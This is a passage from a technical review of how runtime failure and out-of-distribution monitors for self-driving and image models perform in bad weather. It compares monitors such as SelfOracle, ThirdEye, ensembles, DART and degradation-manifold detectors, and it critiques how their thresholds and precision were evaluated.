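| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
| Dropout, 32 repetitions | 22 / 96 / 71 | 26 / 83 / 67 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 / 92 | 44 / 84 / 76 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 / 66 | 12 / 75 / 47 |

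SelfOracle's F3 score was 16 points lower in moderate weather than in extreme weather, and ThirdEye's was 19 points lower. The 50-network ensemble's score was 10 points lower, but the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks scored higher in moderate weather.

These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers report each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test laps. The chosen thresholds allowed 0.1% of sunny scores above them for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. The researchers also picked the best ensemble sizes and dropout settings from their experiments. An engineer has to choose the thresholds and these settings before seeing any failures.

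Another weakness of the comparison is that the laps came from the earlier study, while Grewal and colleagues had to train new copies of DAVE-2 for the ensembles. If the new copies only scored recorded images, their disagreement was used to predict the failures of a different network. The ensembles would then have been partly a separate monitor of the scene, although the paper presents them as a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty.

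Ensembles ran quickly in this test because DAVE-2 is tiny. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 13.6 for dropout with 32 repetitions. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as an ensemble because it computes an attention map for every image. Fifty copies of a large segmentation network would need far more memory and computation than fifty copies of DAVE-2, which take up 4.7 megabytes each.

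### Where the false alarms came from

Grewal and colleagues report that they counted false alarms on sunny laps, one for each set of tests. If so, they did not count alarms in other weather that the car handles, which matters when interpreting the drop from extreme to moderate weather.

The measure would then reward detecting bad weather. A simple sensor that raises an alarm in any rain, snow, fog or darkness, but never in sunshine, would score 100 on both sets. In extreme weather, the 50-network ensemble got the same perfect score that this sensor would get.

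Precision would also be a poor measure of how weather affects a monitor, because it depends on the number of failures. Suppose a monitor raises 10 false alarms on the sunny lap. If it catches 90 failures in the bad-weather laps, its precision is 90%, but if there are only 10 failures and it catches them all, its precision is 50%. The 10-network ensemble had about 1.4 false alarms for every failure caught in extreme weather and 0.04 in moderate weather. SelfOracle had 0.4 in extreme weather and 1.3 in moderate weather. Differences between the sunny laps or in the number of failures could produce both changes.

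The paper isn't consistent on this point. It also says that precision was measured "in anomalous conditions" and claims a low false-alarm rate there. The *ThirdEye* paper contains the same two statements. The figures don't settle the matter. In moderate weather, the 50-network ensemble had a precision of 100% one and two seconds before the failures but 72% at three seconds. With no false alarms on the sunny lap, precision should stay at 100% however many failures the monitor misses. The 72% may come from averaging precision over several conditions and scoring it as zero wherever the monitor caught nothing.

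Both papers also explain their low precision by saying that the 5% threshold should give 95% precision in sunshine. But that threshold sets the share of safe windows that cause an alarm, not the share of alarms that are correct. With 1,000 safe windows and 50 failures, a monitor that catches every failure and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe windows has 50 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 50%.

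Stocco and Calzana's original results are the better guide to false alarms because they come from the weather laps. They suggest that a monitor can meet its false-alarm target in sunshine and still be in alarm for a third to a half of the safe driving in bad weather. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the ensembles, so it's unclear whether their advantage would hold if measured the same way.

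### Later warnings in milder weather

Recall doesn't depend on where the false alarms came from, and it fell from extreme to moderate weather for every monitor. The 10-network ensemble's F3 rose only because its precision did, while its recall fell from 100% to 92%. The table shows the share of failures caught one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Monitor | Extreme weather: 1 s / 2 s / 3 s | Moderate weather: 1 s / 2 s / 3 s |
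|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% / 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 70% |
| Dropout, 32 repetitions | 93% / 100% / 96% | 100% / 86% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 100% / 96% / 89% | 98% / 91% / 62% |
| ThirdEye | 93% / 95% / 93% | 87% / 75% / 62% |

Nearly all of the loss comes at the longer lead times. In moderate weather, four of these five monitors still caught at least 98% of failures one second ahead, but at three seconds they all missed between 21% and 38%.

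I suspect the monitors respond to different things on the two sets. In snow at night, the score may stay above the threshold for most of a lap, so the alarm is already on when a failure happens. In milder weather with a bright sky, the score may rise only after the car has started to drift and the camera has an unusual view of the road. Checking this would require each monitor's scores over whole laps, including the parts where the car drove well.

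The three-second figures matter most in practice, because a warning one second ahead may be of little use to a human driver. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres in one second and 40 metres in three. Stocco and colleagues justify their range of one to three seconds partly by research on seat belts that tighten automatically before a crash, but a seat belt can react much faster than a distracted person can take over the steering.

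The size of the drop in recall is uncertain. Stocco and colleagues counted 349 failures, and about 119 of them (34%) happened in bad weather. Those were spread over two sets of laps, so a ten-point drop could amount to as few as six failures.

The ranking of the two older monitors also changed between the studies, although the laps were the same. ThirdEye did better than SelfOracle on both weather sets in 2022 and worse on both in 2024. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change in scores to their windows, which follow each recording's frame rate instead of a fixed 15 frames. They also gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold. If choices like these can reverse a ranking, small differences between monitors in this simulator are weak evidence that one is better.

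Both studies included laps in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2. In the 2024 test, SelfOracle caught only 57% of the failures on these laps, because an autoencoder cannot detect a faulty steering network from a sunny image. ThirdEye and the 10-network ensemble caught 95%. Monitors that react mainly to the weather will miss such failures.

### Weather and camera faults in CARLA

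The Udacity tracks are simple and have no traffic. CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, adds pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used it in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* to look for dangerous combinations of rain, cloud, time of day, traffic, and blurred or blocked cameras.

The car had three camera monitors. One raised an alarm when an image had too little sharp detail, and another when connected black pixels covered more than 10% of it. The third used a variational autoencoder to detect unfamiliar scenes. On images that included strong brightness, bad weather and camera faults, it reached an F1 score of 95.9%. F1 is like F3 but weights precision and recall equally.

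The autoencoder's alarm is based on evidence accumulated across frames. Each frame gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of normal calibration images with at least as large a reconstruction error. The system combines these p-values into a running number called a martingale. In a common version, each frame multiplies the martingale by 0.5/√p, so a frame with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while an ordinary frame with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Starting from 1, two frames in a row with p = 0.01 give 25, which exceeds the study's alarm threshold of 20, but a single one doesn't. This makes the alarm less sensitive to isolated frames, but steady light rain could still eventually push the martingale over the threshold, even if the car drives well.

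Ramakrishna and colleagues simulated 250 scenes with each of five search methods and rated the risk of every scene. With the best method, 92% of scenes counted as high-risk, compared with 66% for random search. The car broke few rules in these scenes, which the researchers attribute to a well-trained driving network and an effective emergency brake. The brake used radar, so a blurred camera image didn't affect it directly.

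The high-risk label isn't independent evidence that the alarms were justified. The risk score adds the violations the car committed to an estimated collision risk, and that estimate rises with the autoencoder's output. A scene can therefore count as risky largely because the monitor scored it as unusual. The study reports how many scenes were unfamiliar and how many had violations, but it doesn't match individual alarms to the violations that followed.

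Retraining the car's network changed which weather was harmful. The search had found that the original network performed poorly at dusk in heavy rain. After the researchers added 50 high-risk scenes to its training data, the number of scenes with violations fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. Unless someone also retrains the autoencoder, it will keep flagging dusk and rain, and more of those alarms will be false.

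Stocco and colleagues also mention a similar design for emergency braking, SMIRK, which Markus Borg and colleagues describe in a 2022 safety case. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians and pairs an object detector with an out-of-distribution detector based on a variational autoencoder. The second detector needs to flag only conditions that matter to the first, because if it rejected the object detector's output in every shower, the system would often have nothing to act on.

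### Failures that don't recur in another simulator

Every closed-loop result depends on how the simulator models the car's motion and generates its camera images. A failure in one simulator might not happen in another, in which case an alarm that was correct in the first would be false in the second.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often simulators disagree by running lane-keeping networks in Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. In one example, on a 70-metre road with three bends, a network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

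A failure counts as valid if it also happens in the other simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid. A method that ran two independent searches and combined the results reached 65%. The proposed method, which runs every test in several simulators during the search and favours roads on which the simulators agree, reached 70%.

These figures come from varying the bends in the road, not the weather. The search also looks for roads on which a network only just fails, and such borderline cases are probably more likely to differ between simulators than clear failures, such as a car sliding off the road in a blizzard. The rate for the weather laps could therefore be better than 47%. It could also be worse, because each simulator renders rain and fog differently. The SelfOracle study simulated fog by emitting up to 2,000 particles per second,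 and nobody has converted that rate into metres of visibility.

Differences between simulators affect the failure labels and the monitor's scores separately. The labels change if a car that left the road in Udacity stays on it in BeamNG. The scores change because an autoencoder trained on Udacity's sunny scenes would probably score BeamNG's sunny scenes as unusual. Sorokin and colleagues also cite studies in which the same test gave different results when repeated in the same simulator. A failure on a weather lap driven only once may therefore not recur on a second attempt. The 30 moderate laps include only one drive for each kind and strength of weather.

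## Methods meant to keep detectors reliable in bad weather

SelfOracle set its threshold using sunny driving and, by the estimate above, then raised alarms during about half of the safe driving in bad weather. Testing remedies for faults like this can also help identify the cause. If a new threshold is enough, weather only moves the scores up or down. Otherwise, weather changes which inputs look abnormal, and only a different score or different training can help.

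### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

The cheapest remedy keeps the score and gives fog, rain and night their own thresholds. Suppose a monitor's scores on clear days average 0 on frames the model handles and 2 on frames where it fails, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of the handled frames and misses 36% of the failures. Fog raises the handled frames' average to 1, so an engineer sets the fog threshold at 2.645 to bring false alarms back to 5%. What this achieves depends on how the failing frames score in fog:

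| Average score of failing frames in fog | AUROC within fog | Old threshold: false alarms / misses | Fog threshold: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 26% / 9% | 5% / 36% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 26% / 56% | 5% / 87% |

In the first row, fog adds the same amount to every score, and the new threshold restores the clear-day performance exactly. But the monitor then misses more failures in fog than it did with the old threshold, which missed only 9%. In the second row, false alarms also fall to 5%, but the monitor misses nearly every failure. Changing the threshold can't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC within a single condition limits what recalibration can do.

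The engineer also needs the right frames to calibrate on. Suppose the model fails on 20% of foggy frames, and those frames have an average score of 3, as in the first row. Without failure labels, the engineer can only set the threshold so that 5% of all foggy frames exceed it. That threshold is about 3.72, and it misses 76% of the failures instead of 36%, because most of the frames above it are failures. Changes in the fog also matter. If denser fog raises the average score of the frames the model handles to 2, a threshold of 2.645 gives false alarms on 26% of them, the same rate as before the repair.

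### When corruption changes the order

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, measured AUROC within single conditions for 19 existing detectors. They applied each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to pictures of known classes and to five sets of new-class pictures. If corruption added the same amount to every score, AUROC would stay where it was on clean pictures. The table gives the averages for an ImageNet classifier called RegNetY-16GF:

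| Detector | Clean pictures | Both groups corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| GradNorm | 57.3% | 77.4% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% |

ViM, the nearest-neighbour detector and the Mahalanobis detector compare each image with stored statistics from clean training images. Under heavy corruption they gave familiar objects higher abnormality scores than new ones, so changing the threshold would not fix them. GradNorm improved, although it started near chance.

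The reversal doesn't always happen. On CIFAR-100, with a small network trained using AugMix, the same three detectors stayed between 59% and 65% under corruption, which is poor but still better than guessing.

### Updating the reference during use

The same researchers designed their own method, DART, around the idea that the reference has gone stale. They averaged the network's features over all known-class pictures and, separately, over all new-class ones. The line between the two average points separated the groups well under every corruption, but its direction changed with the corruption. DART tries to follow that line without labels, using two running averages called prototypes, one for normal inputs and one for abnormal ones. It works on batches of 200 pictures:

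1. In the first batch, it scores each picture by its top softmax probability. Otsu's method, which looks for the cut that makes the two resulting groups as compact as possible, splits the batch into presumed normal and presumed abnormal pictures. The average features of each group become the first prototypes.
2. In the next batch, each picture gets the score d₁/(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is its distance from the normal prototype and d₂ its distance from the abnormal one. A picture three times as far from the normal prototype as from the abnormal one scores 0.75.
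3. Otsu's method splits this batch by the new scores. DART drops pictures that lie unusually far from their own prototype and averages the rest of each group.
4. Each prototype becomes 80% of its old value plus 20% of the new average. After ten batches, about 89% of a prototype comes from recent pictures.
5. Every tenth batch, DART checks whether the prototypes have changed places. It compares both with the average of the pictures that the softmax score presumes normal. If the "normal" prototype is more than twice as far from that average as the "abnormal" one, and also points in a less similar direction, it swaps them.

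DART runs these steps on several layers of the network and averages the scores, because different corruptions damage different layers. In one example, Gaussian noise made the groups harder to tell apart in the late layers, and defocus blur did so in the early ones. DART leaves the network unchanged, whereas ATTA adjusts it to each image.

On the corrupted ImageNet images, DART reached an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN, the next best. FPR95 fell from 59% to 19%. Lee and colleagues calculated both metrics separately for each batch, so neither shows how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

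Much of the damage under corruption seems to come from the outdated reference, since DART recovers a good ranking from the same network's features. An exception is ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. DART's AUROC there fell from 99.8% to 66.6% when both the ImageNet and ImageNet-O images were corrupted, barely above the best older detector. The features may have lost the information that separates the two sets, or DART may have failed to find it.

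The size of the gain also depends on the network. With ResNet-50, DART averaged 88.0% under corruption and ODIN 86.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, another method, OODD, had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6% against 77.7%. OODD keeps a store of training features and adds unusual test features to it as they arrive. On ImageNet that store takes more than 5 gigabytes, while DART's prototypes take 0.04 megabytes.

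In the same study, a standard CLIP detector fell from 96.4% on clean pictures to 81.4% under the most severe corruptions, while DART reached 96.3% on the same corrupted pictures. The finding that CLIP detectors stay roughly stable under common corruptions may therefore not extend to the strongest ones.

### What the stream has to contain

DART's main tests fed it batches that were half normal and half abnormal, which no road provides. Lee and colleagues varied the mixture with ImageNet as the normal data and photographs of plants and animals as the abnormal data:

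| Share of normal pictures | AUROC, standard start | AUROC, balanced start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7% | |
| 50% | 96.5% | |
| 80% | 93.9% | |
| 90% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 99% | | 89.2% |

The balanced start gives DART five batches of half normal and half abnormal pictures before the real stream begins, and afterwards the prototypes change more slowly. This recovers most of the lost performance but requires 500 abnormal pictures in advance. A carmaker could load them from a stored collection, though they wouldn't show that day's weather.

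No published test covers a drive on which every input is abnormal, and AUROC can't be calculated for one because it compares abnormal inputs with normal ones. Judging by its steps, the method would probably fail on such a drive, because Otsu's method always splits the frames into two groups. If every frame scores between 0.7 and 0.9, it cuts at about 0.8 and the lower half goes into the normal prototype. After ten batches that prototype would consist almost entirely of abnormal frames, and the detector would treat such frames as normal. The swap check couldn't prevent this, since it relies on a softmax split of the same frames. On a drive with only normal frames, the same cut would label some of them abnormal.

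DART was built for cases like a drive that is unusual only because of fog. It treats every corrupted image of a known class as normal, even if the classifier mislabels it. It should therefore reduce the false alarms that weather causes in a search for new objects, but it gives no warning when fog causes the classifier to make a mistake.

DART also needs the weather to affect known-class and new-class pictures about equally. When the researchers applied the severest level of a corruption to the known-class pictures and a milder level to the new-class ones, AUROC fell to 0.3% or 0.4%, which means the detector ranked the two groups almost exactly backwards. They suspect that the heavily corrupted known-class pictures had lower softmax probabilities than the lightly corrupted new-class ones, which made the swap check give the wrong result. They consider such a difference in severity unlikely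 in practice because both groups share one environment.

Real fog weakens that defence if the detector scores each object separately. At a fog density of 0.02 per metre, a familiar car 100 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast, while an unfamiliar object 20 metres away keeps 67%.

### Measuring the degradation itself

A different remedy is to detect the bad weather itself. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, attached a small extra network to the features of an object detector and trained it to sort images by their damage instead of their content. In the resulting arrangement, called a degradation manifold, images with similar kinds of damage lie close together.

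Training applies the same random sequence of distortions, such as blur followed by compression, to two unrelated clean images. The network learns to assign similar output vectors to these two images and dissimilar vectors to images distorted by different sequences. To teach it finer distinctions, training also crops the middle of each distorted image and enlarges it, which loses some resolution, and the network has to separate the enlarged version from the uncropped one. An image's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector of clean images. The threshold comes from clean images alone and stays fixed unless, for example, the camera changes.

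On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the monitor separated clean from artificially corrupted images with an AUROC of 88.6% at the mildest severity and 97.1% at the strongest. When set to falsely flag 5% of clean images, it missed 26% of the mildly corrupted images and 9% of the severely corrupted ones. GRAM, one of the strongest older feature-based detectors in this test, missed 84% of the mildly corrupted images and 46% of the severely corrupted ones.

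Most of the gain at mild severity came from having damaged examples to train on. Becker and colleagues also trained a plain classifier to separate clean images from damaged ones, using the same features and images. It reached 85.4% at the mildest level, compared with 63.6% for the distance between untrained detector features and their clean average. Ordinary features seem to hold enough information to recognise damage, but distance alone doesn't capture it.

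Artificial darkening was an exception. AUROC was between 49% and 51% at the first four of five levels and jumped to 98% at the fifth. A detector that works only when the image is almost black would be of little use at dusk.

### From synthetic weather to real weather

Becker and colleagues then tested the monitor on three driving collections, treating clear-weather images as normal. The table gives AUROC for two versions of the monitor, one trained on general image damage such as blur, noise and compression, and the other trained on artificial weather as well.

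| Real condition | Collection | General damage only | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Seeing Through Fog | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Dense fog | Seeing Through Fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| Heavy rain | Seeing Through Fog | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| Heavy rain | BDD100K | 65.0% | 88.5% |
| Heavy snow | DSERT-RoLL | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| Heavy rain | DSERT-RoLL | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| Dense fog | DSERT-RoLL | 91.0% | 97.3% |
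| Light snow | DSERT-RoLL | 51.3% | 81.0% |
| Light rain | DSERT-RoLL | 60.3% | 77.6% |

The monitor detected real fog less reliably than synthetic fog. Without having trained on weather, it detected even the mildest synthetic fog with an AUROC of 98.7%. On real dense fog, its AUROC was 77.4% in one collection and 91.0% in the other.

Training on artificial weather helped in every row, so its benefits carry over at least partly to real weather. The gain varied widely, though. It was 24 points for heavy rain in BDD100K but 3 points for heavy snow in Seeing Through Fog, where the monitor still ranked a snowy image below a clear one more than a quarter of the time. The datasets differ in cameras and locations as well as weather, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the uneven results.

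The tests also favour the monitor. For the rain images in Seeing Through Fog and BDD100K, the researchers removed doubtful cases by hand, such as scenes with a wet road but no visible rain, to get a clean boundary between the groups. Cars encounter such cases on the road too. The two rows for light weather are probably closer to everyday driving.

### Why a correct weather alarm doesn't show a failure

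A monitor can recognise bad weather perfectly and still predict errors poorly, as Guérin and colleagues found when they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector on corrupted images. Becker and colleagues likewise describe their score as a warning that images have departed from normal conditions, not as a calibrated predictor of failure. The object detector still handles some degraded images easily and fails on some clear ones.

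One study compared a monitor's AUROC with an object detector's loss of average precision for 24 kinds of image damage at five strengths each. The rank correlation was 0.85, so damage that was easier to spot generally did more harm. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because AUROC levels off near 100% while the loss keeps varying. Each of the 120 data points covers a whole set of images, so the results apply to kinds of damage and don't show whether the monitor can identify which of two foggy frames hides a pedestrian from the object detector.

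The score isn't a dependable measure of severity either. The average distance from the clean reference rose steadily with severity for only five of 19 standard corruptions, and for Gaussian noise and defocus blur it mostly fell. Raising the threshold therefore wouldn't let an engineer tolerate slight noise and still stop the car in heavy noise, because the alarm would stop going off for heavy noise first.

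### Training with weather and with invented objects

Training a monitor can also change the model it monitors, which may cause problems because an object detector should ignore haze that a weather monitor needs to notice. Becker and colleagues found that training an object detector's features only to recognise image damage badly reduced its ability to find objects. Training for both goals at once recovered much of the loss but not all of it. Their main design therefore leaves the object detector unchanged and runs the monitor beside it, which adds 0.67 milliseconds per image.

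Training on varied weather can help a network find new objects by teaching it to ignore haze. AugMix gave modest gains of this sort on corrupted photographs, but *Generalize or Detect?* found that such training can also make unknown objects harder to find.

Outlier exposure usually relies on abnormal images that differ from the known ones in everything, including background and style, so a network can learn to notice an unusual background instead of an unusual object. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, which is meant to avoid this by altering a known image so that the object changes while "nuisance" features, such as the grass behind it, mostly stay the same.

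SONA starts by adding a random amount of noise to a known picture, such as one of a barn. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided towards a different class, such as an airliner. At each step the model predicts the noise once with the barn label and once without it. The areas where the two predictions differ most carry the meaning of "barn". SONA pushes these areas away from the barn label and steers the areas where the predictions differ least back towards the original picture. It adds the features of the airliner only outside the preserved areas.

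The classifier then trains on each picture together with its altered version. It learns to classify the original, to spread its prediction evenly over the known classes for the altered version, and to reduce what the features of the two have in common. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones, Yoon and colleagues report an AUROC of about 88% on new classes similar to these, roughly 6 points above earlier methods.

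That evidence concerns confusion between similar objects, so it bears only indirectly on weather. SONA keeps whatever background the original picture had. If every training photograph shows a sunny road, every invented outlier will too, and the network will learn nothing about fog. SONA also trains the network to spread its prediction evenly across the known classes when a picture closely resembles known ones. The sensitive-robust dilemma should be strongest here, because a foggy barn may look more like an altered barn than like a clear one. Measuring accuracy and false alarms on foggy pictures of known classes would test this.

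### Unlabelled images from deployment

A carmaker can train a detector on images collected from cars already on the road instead of on invented outliers. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) proposes a training framework called SCONE for such "wild" data, which are an unlabeled mix of ordinary images, known classes under changed conditions, and new classes. SCONE uses this mix to train a detector for new classes and also to make the classifier more accurate under changed conditions.

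A wide margin between the detector's boundary and the ordinary data is important in the theory, and it could matter in fog. Suppose ordinary pictures score 0 on average, foggy pictures of known classes 1.5 and new classes 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at 1.645 flags 44% of the foggy pictures as new. Moving it out to 2.75 cuts these false alarms to 11% but raises misses on new classes from 1% to 11%. If the new objects resemble known ones and average only 2, the wider margin misses 77% of them. A margin on its own helps only when weather changes the score less than new content does.

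*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports gains in both detection and accuracy under changed conditions. The approach suits weather better than artificial corruption does, because the data contain the rain and darkness that the cars actually meet. However, the data cover only the conditions met during collection, so images gathered in a wet autumn contain no snow. The data are also unlabeled, so the detector can't learn to flag the foggy frames that the classifier got wrong, and protection against those errors has to come from the improved classifier.
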